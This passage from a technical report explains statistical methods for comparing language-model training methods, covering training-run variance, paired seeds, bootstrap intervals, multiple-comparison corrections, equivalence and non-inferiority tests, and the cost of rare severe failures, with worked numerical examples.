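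A developer has to calculate the number of questions separately from the number of runs. In Miller's example, 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. If σ is 2 points, detecting the same difference between two methods with the same power would take seven runs of each, even with unlimited questions.

Using too few runs also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With one run per method and a σ of 2 points, only gaps larger than 5.5 points are significant. If the true difference is one point, every significant result will overstate its size at least fivefold, and some will favour the wrong method.

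### Dividing a budget between runs and questions

To decide where money helps most, one can split the variance of the difference into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S_A-\bar S_B) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{Rn}$$

Here n is again the number of questions, ω² measures how much the gap between the methods varies from question to question, and τ² is the noise left in one run's answer to one question. A question's general difficulty doesn't appear because it is the same for both methods and cancels. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds, uses a similar breakdown with maps in place of questions.

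Suppose a training run costs $100, and answering and grading a question costs one cent. Let σ be 2 points, or 0.02 as a proportion, with ω² = 0.04 and τ² = 0.071, which together match the paired example above. One run of each method and 1,000 questions cost $220 and give a band of ±6.1 points. Spending another $220 on questions raises their number to 12,000 and narrows the band to ±5.6 points. Spending that $220 on a second run of each method instead narrows the band to ±4.4 points.

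Extra runs have their own limit, because they don't reduce the middle term. With only 100 questions, that term alone gives a band of ±3.9 points, however many models the developer trains. If ω² is small, the best number of questions is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of a question}}}$$

which is about 1,300 in this example. A run that costs a hundred times as much justifies ten times as many questions. Messing recommends estimating the variances with a small pilot before choosing the full design, and found that this approach halved the error on MMLU for the same budget.

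When one method costs more per run than the other, running both equally often wastes money. If both have the same σ, each method's number of runs should be inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per run. For example, if the expensive method costs six times as much, five expensive runs and twelve cheap ones cost the same as six runs of each, but give 15% less training variance in the estimated difference.

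Repeated runs can also vary more than the seed without using extra compute. Tuning both methods afresh for every trial would be ideal but would take a lot of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a procedure using 51 times less compute came closer to this ideal when they varied more of the random choices in each trial. A developer with five runs could therefore change the sample of training data in each run, along with the data order and the adapter's starting values.

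### Sharing seeds between methods

Developers can give each run of method A the same seed as one run of method B and compare the results in pairs. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the variance formula for shared seeds. If both methods have the same σ and their scores have correlation ρ across seeds, it becomes

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{R}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the scores of paired runs halves the variance of the estimated difference between methods, so five pairs give the same precision as ten independent runs of each method. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

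Pairing seeds is most likely to reduce variance when the seed controls the same things in both methods. Two variants of DPO can use the same adapter initialization and see the same pairs in the same order, so an unlucky order might hurt both. PPO also uses its seed to sample rollouts, which DPO doesn't do, so there is less reason to expect the results of PPO and DPO to be correlated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found gains in an economic simulation but leaves open whether they extend to training pipelines.

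Pairing also has a drawback when there are few runs. With three runs per method, a paired analysis estimates the noise from only three differences, while an unpaired analysis uses all six scores. The paired interval is then narrower only if ρ, the correlation between paired scores, exceeds about 0.58. With ten runs per method, ρ needs to exceed only about 0.14. Developers should choose the analysis before they see the scores, because trying both and keeping the narrower interval would produce too many false positives.

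### Resampling runs and questions together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data instead of working out each variance separately. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released models from many repeated training runs of Google's early language model BERT, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a version for comparing training procedures. It resamples both the training runs and the test questions.

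For two methods with independent runs, a bootstrap program draws R runs of each method at random with replacement, so a run can appear more than once or not at all. It then draws n questions in the same way, uses them for every selected run, and records the difference between the methods' average scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences forms the confidence interval. If the questions come in clusters, the program should draw whole clusters, and if the methods share seeds, it should draw pairs of runs with the same seed.

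The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of runs. With one run per method, it selects the same run every time and so treats training variance as zero. With three, its intervals are still far too narrow. The three Greek runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and resampling them gives a 95% interval of 68.7 to 76.4 for the average. An interval based on the t distribution runs from 62.9 to 84.7. The t interval assumes normally distributed scores, which three runs can't confirm, but it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few runs.

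Permutation tests have a similar limit. They measure how often randomly relabelling the runs gives a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10, even if one method scores 30 points higher. With four runs of each, the smallest is 0.03.

A mixed-effects model can also account for both sources of chance. It estimates an average for each method and treats runs and questions as random deviations from it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports that leaving the individual questions out of a model raised the standard error of a comparison from 1.30 to 1.57 points. Leaving out the runs would instead lower the standard error and make methods look more reliably different than they are.

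### Comparing more than two methods

Each additional comparison is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. Testing every pair at the 5% level found at least one false difference in 19% of simulations.

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, m, reduced that rate to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are false. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k smallest p-values as significant.

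Suppose a developer compares five new methods with DPO and gets the p-values below.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One difference is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an early search, where a false positive leads only to an unnecessary follow-up experiment. Holm is the better choice when a developer is deciding whether to pay for a method that costs several times as much.

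Correcting for multiple comparisons can change conclusions even on large tests. Chandrahas (2026) reexamined the published MMLU scores of nine models in a paper on *evalci*, a software library for such analyses. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairs. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points, and without the correction each would have had a p-value of about 0.02 or 0.03 by the usual formula. The tests were unpaired because only the total scores were public, and a paired analysis might have confirmed some of the gaps.

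Stricter significance thresholds also make real differences harder to detect. Li's threshold of 0.0026 for 19 variants of DPO raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.01 and the number of runs needed by about 75%. If σ is 2.3 points, close to what Li measured for DPO, five runs per variant give at most a 40% chance of detecting a real four-point advantage at this threshold. ORPO's lead is about that size.

None of these corrections allows for training variance, so the p-values themselves have to come from repeated runs.

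### When only one run is affordable

A developer who can train only one model with each method can still report the paired difference and its standard error, as long as the report describes them as a comparison of two models rather than two methods. The report should also state which sources of variation the error bars include. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a command line, are based on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Messing found that these intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but that all 16 pairs overlapped when the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and agent software.

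It is also useful to report how much training variance the result could withstand. If D is the observed gap and SE its paired standard error, the gap remains significant as long as σ is below

$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{(D/1.96)^2-\mathrm{SE}^2}{2}}$$

A five-point gap with a standard error of 1.35 points is significant only if σ, the standard deviation between runs, is below 1.5 points. The gap would be convincing in a set-up whose results vary as little as the programming runs of Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, but not in one like the Greek study. The one-point lead isn't significant even if σ is zero.

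Averaging the last few checkpoints doesn't remove the need for this calculation. Wang compared two training runs on a set of software-repair tasks. Averaging each over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. That is strong evidence that one run was better, but each method still had only one run.

If one method is cheap, the developer can repeat that one alone. Suppose six runs of the cheap method average 75 with a standard deviation of 2, and the expensive method's only run scores 76. A seventh cheap run would fall within

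$$75 \pm 2.57\times 2\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac16} \approx 75\pm5.6$$

95% of the time, so the expensive run would have to score about 81 to stand out.

### Borrowing variance from smaller models

Developers could also measure σ on a small model and use it for a large one. This is better than assuming that σ is zero, but there is little evidence on how well σ transfers between models. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models varied more between seeds than their 32-billion-parameter ones, so using the smaller models' σ for the larger ones would have made comparisons more cautious. That result comes from only three runs per setting on a single task, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Kirouane and Petrocheilos judged results for other companies' models against the 7.7-point range of their three repeated Qwen runs, and describe this as "an assumption carried across, not a measurement".

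A borrowed figure should at least come from the same training method, data and metric. In Wang's results, the effect of the training seed differed between two benchmarks, so even one set of models has no single σ. The scores should also be in a similar range. If the small model fails nearly every question, its scores can't differ much between runs, while those of a larger model that solves half of them can vary far more.

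When small runs supply the standard deviation for large ones, a high estimate is safer than the measured value. If five small runs have a standard deviation of one point, the true σ could be as high as 2.4 points with 95% confidence. Using 2.4 widens the band for comparing one large run of each method from ±2.8 to ±6.6 points. This accounts only for the small number of runs, not for any difference between small and large models.

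A single repeat on the large model gives some check on that difference. If σ is one point, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 2.8 points only 5% of the time, so a larger gap would be good reason to abandon the borrowed figure. A smaller gap is weaker evidence in its favour, because two runs with a σ of 3 points would also differ by less than 2.8 points about half the time.

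## When equal scores justify the cheaper method

A noisy comparison will usually find no significant difference even when one method is clearly better. That result alone therefore doesn't justify choosing the cheaper method, though developers often assume it does. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the cheaper method is really 3 points worse. With one run of each method, the gap will fail to reach significance more than four times in five. A developer who took that as proof of equality would accept the three-point loss, and testing less would make that mistake even more likely.

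To support a claim of equality, the developer has to reverse the test by first assuming that the loss is too large to accept and then checking whether the data rule that out.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Both kinds of test need a margin, M, which is the largest loss of quality the developer will accept as unimportant. Let d be the cheap method's true average score minus the expensive method's. A non-inferiority test checks whether the cheap method is worse by no more than M. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on evaluating prediction models, writes the two hypotheses as

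$$H_0: d \le -M \qquad\text{versus}\qquad H_1: d > -M$$

and recommends the test for a candidate model that is cheaper or simpler than the reference.

An equivalence test checks whether d lies between −M and +M. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each boundary at the 5% level and requires both tests to pass. Since d can't be beyond both boundaries at once, the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

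One can read both results from a 90% confidence interval for d, which leaves 5% on each side. The cheaper method is non-inferior if the whole interval is above −M, and the two methods are equivalent if the whole interval is also below +M. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) uses a stricter 95% interval. In its example, a scheduling program uses 40% less computing than the program it is compared with, and the interval for the difference in delay runs from −1.1% to +1.4%. With a margin of 2%, the two are equivalent. The paper also gives an interval for the saving, 36% to 44%, because a measured saving is uncertain too.

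Two methods can be equivalent and still differ detectably. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to GPT-4o mini, using ratings of sound quality on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229. This excludes zero but falls within the margin of 0.25, so the difference is probably real but too small to matter by that standard. A 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to just over 0.25 and fail the stricter test. Developers should therefore choose both the margin and the confidence level before seeing the results.

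### Testing Li's DPO variants for equivalence

Li found none of the DPO variants significantly better than the original and concluded that practitioners "can safely use vanilla DPO". The comparison with KTO, with five runs of each method, shows how little the data can support that. KTO averaged 50.48% with a standard deviation of 2.11 points, and DPO averaged 49.76% with a standard deviation of 2.27. The difference is 0.72 points, and its standard error is

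$$\sqrt{\frac{2.11^2+2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.39$$

With about eight degrees of freedom, the 90% interval for KTO's score minus DPO's extends 1.86 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −1.9 to +3.3 points. Because this range goes beyond one point in both directions, the data can't establish equivalence within one point.

The same calculation gives different answers for other variants. The table uses a margin of three points, chosen only for illustration.

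| Variant | Difference from DPO | 90% interval | Li's p-value | Non-inferior within 3 points | Equivalent within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.1 | +2.0 to +6.3 | 0.013 | yes | no |
| KTO | +0.7 | −1.9 to +3.3 | 0.62 | yes | no |
| Hinge | +0.1 | −2.7 to +2.9 | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| ODPO | −1.4 | −4.7 to +1.9 | 0.45 | no | no |
| SimPO | −11.5 | −14.1 to −9.0 | below 0.0001 | no | no |

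KTO and ODPO both have large p-values, but only KTO is non-inferior. No variant could have passed the equivalence test with a two-point margin. DPO's scores varied so much that the confidence interval for the difference would have extended more than two points each way even if a variant's average had matched DPO's.

A developer considering ORPO needs to know only that it isn't worse than DPO, because ORPO needs no reference model and so should take less compute. ORPO missed the strict threshold for being better than DPO, but even at that threshold the data rule out a loss of more than about 1.2 points. That limit assumes that the five runs of each variant really differed, which is uncertain because of the seed fault in Li's software.

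Li reports that five runs per method give 80% power to detect a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But five runs give 80% power only for a difference of about two standard deviations, which is 4.6 points for DPO. The chance of detecting a one-point difference was about 10%.

If KTO and DPO are truly equal, showing that they are equivalent within one point would take about 83 runs of each for 80% power. That is affordable at this model size, since Li's training times imply about 60 GPU-hours, or $180 at Li's price, plus evaluation. If KTO is really 0.7 points better, the equivalence test would need about 660 runs of each method, because the true difference is so close to the margin. A non-inferiority test would need only 21. A developer who would be happy to find that the cheaper method is better needs only the non-inferiority test.

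Showing that two methods are equivalent takes far fewer runs when scores vary little between runs. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models with five ways of routing tokens to subnetworks, using three seeds for each. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and set an equivalence margin of one unit. All ten pairs were equivalent within that margin, though six differed detectably. Their test resampled batches of text instead of training runs, so it compared the particular models they trained. Recalculating from the published scores of the 15 runs supports equivalence between the methods too, because none of the ten 90% intervals for the differences extends beyond 0.9. The standard deviations between runs were at most 0.25, a quarter of the margin.

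### Setting the margin

The margin should reflect what a lost point costs. If the expensive method costs C_A, the cheap one costs C_B, and each lost point costs v over the model's use, the saving covers a loss of up to

$$M = \frac{C_A-C_B}{v}$$

Suppose the two methods cost $60,000 and $10,000, and the model will handle 500,000 tasks. If each failed task costs $5 to fix, every percentage point drop in the success rate adds 5,000 failures and $25,000 in costs. The $50,000 saved by using the cheaper method would cover a drop of two points. With ten times as many tasks, it would cover only 0.2 points. The same pair of scores can therefore justify the cheaper method for a small product but not for a large one.

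This calculation assumes that a one-point loss on the test corresponds to a one-point loss in use, which is often doubtful. A developer who suspects that the test understates real losses should use a smaller margin. Different measures also need different margins, since a one-point rise in harmful answers may do far more harm than a one-point drop in accuracy. If the cheaper method has to pass on every measure, the developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a method that should fail on one measure would be accepted only if it wrongly passed the test for that measure.

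Researchers often choose a margin in other ways. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose between fixed options, used two points because its tests of 2,000 items couldn't reliably detect a smaller difference. The paper acknowledges that the margin isn't based on a cost, and advises anyone for whom errors are expensive to use a smaller one. A margin chosen this way reflects the precision of the test and doesn't establish whether a two-point loss is acceptable.

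A margin chosen after the results are known provides almost no protection against a false claim of equivalence, because every interval fits within some margin. Someone who has seen KTO's interval of −1.9 to +3.3 could choose 3.5 points and claim equivalence. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changing how models call software tools by altering their internal activations, discloses that a reviewer suggested its seven-point margin after the main results were known. All five intervals fit within that margin, but *PRISM* labels the finding exploratory and warns that nobody had established that a seven-point difference was negligible.

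Researchers without a defensible margin can report the smallest one their data would support. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked open models whether someone had altered their internal computation. Guessing would score 50%, and his equivalence test showed that any advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points. Readers can compare that limit with the margin their own costs imply.

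Anthropic's claim that its small dataset nearly matched production training is also a claim of equivalence, and it would hold only if the equivalence margin were more than seven points.

### An audit of "near-lossless" claims

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited how developers of compressed models support claims of equivalence. Compression stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run rather than to train, but developers defend it with the same kind of near-equal scores. Singh collected 17 such claims from papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and found 16 eligible for the audit.

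None of the 16 papers had set a numerical margin beforehand, and none had released the answers to individual questions on the tests behind the claim. Five gave too little information for Singh to assess. Ten of the other 11 used tests with enough questions for a two-point margin, by Singh's calculation. The paper that introduced the GPTQ compression method used 1,838 questions, fewer than the 2,010 that Singh estimated were needed, though that estimate depends on an assumed rate of disagreement between the models. The audit doesn't find that any claim is false, and many may well be true.

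Singh's calculation starts from p_d, the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{M}\right)^2$$

On MMLU, the original and compressed models typically disagreed on 14% of questions (p_d = 0.14), so a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions and a one-point margin requires 8,656. GPQA is harder but typically requires only 749 questions for a two-point margin, because the models disagreed on a smaller share of its questions.

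These numbers give an equivalence test about 60% power when the models are truly equal, not the 80% Singh reports, because chance can push the result past either boundary. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises every question count by 39%, to about 3,000 for MMLU. Some of the ten claims that passed the audit might then fall short of the required count. The published numbers are correct for a non-inferiority test with 80% power.

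Evaluations often establish neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Singh divided 1,707 published pairs of models and tasks into an older and a newer group. Tests showed neither result for 69% of the older pairs and 78% of the newer ones. Of the newer pairs, 17% were equivalent within two points and 6% differed significantly.

Even when the original and compressed models had exactly the same accuracy, they usually got different questions right (in 128 of 145 pairs). A developer replacing a model that customers already use should care about this, because customers whose tasks stop working aren't helped by improvements on other customers' tasks.

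Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text when compressing a model. He compressed four models with each method, tested them on two benchmarks, and repeated the comparison with five samples. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Changing the sample is much like changing the training seed, so claims about these methods also need repeated runs.

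### Checking the measurement with a null test

An equivalence claim also requires a measurement that shows zero difference when nothing has changed and detects a loss when there is one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, checked both in a study of cheaper ways to run models. The unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and a judge rated every answer from 1 to 7. The difference between the two sets of ratings should be zero, and it was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

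A second null test used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. A nonzero result may therefore mean the software is faulty, and the test revealed two faults during development. The result was +0.05 on a Qwen model and −0.14 on a Llama model. The interval for the Llama result just excluded zero, so even a careful design can show a small false loss.

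Kaplan compared each modified model with the average of the two unmodified answers, using a margin of 0.3 rating points set before the run. Storing the weights with 4 bits instead of 16 passed, as did a looser version of speculative decoding. Storing them with 3 bits failed, as did two methods that skip some of the model's layers. Kaplan had expected the layer-skipping methods to fail, so their failure also showed that the measurement could detect a loss.

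The average loss depended heavily on the task. The 3-bit version lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A developer who mixed many easy prompts with a few hard ones could therefore find equivalent scores overall and miss a large loss on the hard ones. Testing each kind of task separately takes more prompts. By Kaplan's figures, measuring a difference to within 0.2 points takes about 70 prompts, and to within 0.05 points about 1,100.

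Comparing two answers from one model isn't a sufficient null test for training methods, because it doesn't capture the variance between training runs. The developer should also train two models with the same method and compare them as though they came from different methods. Kaplan did this on a small scale in the study of fine-tuning on harmful advice, and the repeated runs agreed within their intervals.

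That study also shows the limits of a small safety test. With 35 harmful requests, the test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. Even if two models had refused the same share of requests, the 90% interval would have extended at least 6.5 points each way, so a developer couldn't use the test to show that a cheaper method is as safe as an expensive one within five points.

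### Two rules for choosing a method

A developer can require proof of non-inferiority before accepting the cheaper method, or choose the method with the higher expected value after costs. These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the developer is again comparing the $60,000 and $10,000 methods, with a non-inferiority margin of two points. The developer has trained two models with each method and has enough questions to ignore evaluation noise. The developer also knows from earlier work that σ, the standard deviation between runs, is 1.5 points. The cheaper method's average score is 0.5 points lower.

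The standard error is 1.5 points, so the 90% interval runs from −3.0 to +2.0. Because the interval extends below −2, the cheap method fails the non-inferiority test and the developer keeps paying for the expensive one. The expected-value rule compares averages instead. The 0.5-point average loss costs $12,500 and the cheap method saves $50,000, so this rule favors the cheap method by $37,500.

The rules disagree because the non-inferiority test considers only the probability that the true loss exceeds two points, while the expected-value rule weighs each possible loss by its size and probability. If the developer had no prior reason to favour any particular difference, the probability of a loss above two points is about 16%. The non-inferiority test allows only 5%, however small the excess might be.

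If the margin equals the break-even loss, a cheaper method that passes the non-inferiority test also has the higher expected value. If the margin is wider, the method can pass and still have the lower expected value. For example, with a conventional margin of three points, a large study might measure a loss of 2.4 points with an interval from −2.8 to −2.0. The cheaper method would pass, but using it would save $50,000 in training and lose $60,000 in quality per model.

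The expected-value rule works well when the developer bears the losses, can estimate them, and can change course later. It is harder to defend when the savings go to the developer and the losses fall on users. The rule is also easy to misuse, because an estimate of d is too favourable if the developer picked the cheap method as the best of many it tried.

The non-inferiority rule has its own problems. The result depends on how many runs the developer could afford, so a developer with a small study will keep an expensive method almost regardless of its price. Using the rule repeatedly can also lower quality. If each new method only has to score within two points of the one before, five replacements could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing the test. Comparing each new method with the original prevents this.

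Earlier evidence can greatly change the expected value. In the example that opened the report, the expensive method led by one point, with a standard error of about 3.1 once training variance was included. Based on that result alone, there is about a 37% chance that its true lead exceeds two points. Suppose the developer believes from earlier comparisons that the differences between such methods are centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The expected lead then falls to about 0.1 points, and the chance that it exceeds two points falls to about 2%. Nearly all of the confidence that the lead is small comes from the earlier comparisons, so they have to be relevant. For instance, an average gap measured on general benchmarks would be a poor guide to competition programming, where Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap.

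### When another run is worth buying

Another run is worth buying only if it could change the decision and the likely benefit exceeds its price. Let a be the distance between the current estimate and the break-even point. Let s be the standard deviation of the change in the estimate that the new data are expected to cause, so that s² is the squared standard error now minus the squared standard error afterwards. With normally distributed errors and no other prior information, the expected benefit for each model that will use the result is

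$$v\,s\left[\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{a}{s}\right)-\tfrac{a}{s}\Big(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a}{s}\right)\Big)\right]$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In the example, the estimate is −0.5 and the break-even point is −2, so a is 1.5. One more run of each method would cost $70,000 and lower the standard error from 1.5 to 1.22, which makes s about 0.87. The expected benefit is about $370 per model, so the runs would pay for themselves only if the decision applied to at least about 190 models. Even knowing d exactly would be worth only $3,100 per model. The developer should choose the cheaper method and stop testing this measure.

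If the cheap method had instead trailed by exactly two points, the decision would be as close as possible. Another run of each method would then be worth about $8,600 per model and would pay for itself with nine models. Repeating only the cheap method would be better still, because it would cost $10,000 and be worth about $6,100 per model, so it would pay for itself with two models.

### Rare, severe failures

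Average scores are weak evidence about rare but severe failures. If a model fails independently with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials and a p of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. So a model that passes all 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 1,500 failures in 500,000 uses. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

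The limit holds only if the trials are independent and the judge detects the failures. If the 1,000 trials are ten rewordings each of 100 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the limit is about 3%. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, a limit of 0.3% becomes almost 0.4%. The limit also applies only to situations like those tested, which may exclude those that clever users will create.

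A developer who plans to reuse a method needs to know how often it produces a bad model. One model's score can't show that, so the training has to be repeated. Even if five training runs all produce models without a serious fault, the method could still produce a seriously faulty model in as many as 45% of runs.

Comparing two methods' failure rates is harder than setting a limit on one method's rate. Detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1% with 80% power takes about 23,500 trials of each model.

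Severe failures can also outweigh any saving on training. If each one costs $1 million, a $50,000 saving over 500,000 tasks pays for only 0.05 additional failures, or one per 10 million tasks. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 30 million trials without a failure, so ordinary testing can't show that severe failures are rare enough to justify the cheaper method.

Testing can't justify the expensive method on this measure either. A perfect score on 1,000 trials leaves the same 0.3% upper limit on the failure rate for both methods. A higher training cost isn't evidence that the expensive method prevents these failures, so the developer would need other evidence, such as results from deliberate attempts to cause them. With either method, the developer needs protection that doesn't depend on knowing the failure rate, such as restricting what the model can do, monitoring its use, and releasing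 it to a few users first.

### What the savings can pay for

The cheaper method has a stronger case when the developer can spend the savings on improving the model. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, for example, changing the preference data affected scores much more than switching from DPO to PPO. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore compare the expensive method with the cheaper method plus better data, rather than with the cheaper method alone.

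The developer can also spend the savings on more testing. If generating and grading a test conversation costs ten cents, $50,000 pays for 500,000 conversations. If none of them contained a failure, the limit on the failure rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.0006%. If some did, the developer could train against those failures, perhaps several times, because each run of the cheap method costs little. A developer who had spent the whole budget on one expensive run would be less likely to find those failures and less able to fix them. Money spent on testing and retraining can't also count as savings when the developer sets the margin.

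Developers can try the cheaper method first and pay for the expensive one only if the result isn't good enough. If the methods cost $10,000 and $60,000, this lowers the expected training cost as long as the cheaper method has more than a one-in-six chance of producing a good enough model. Developers need a fixed standard for quality, since they won't have a model trained with the expensive method for comparison. Their test must also detect the failures that matter, or the cheaper model may pass only because the test missed them.
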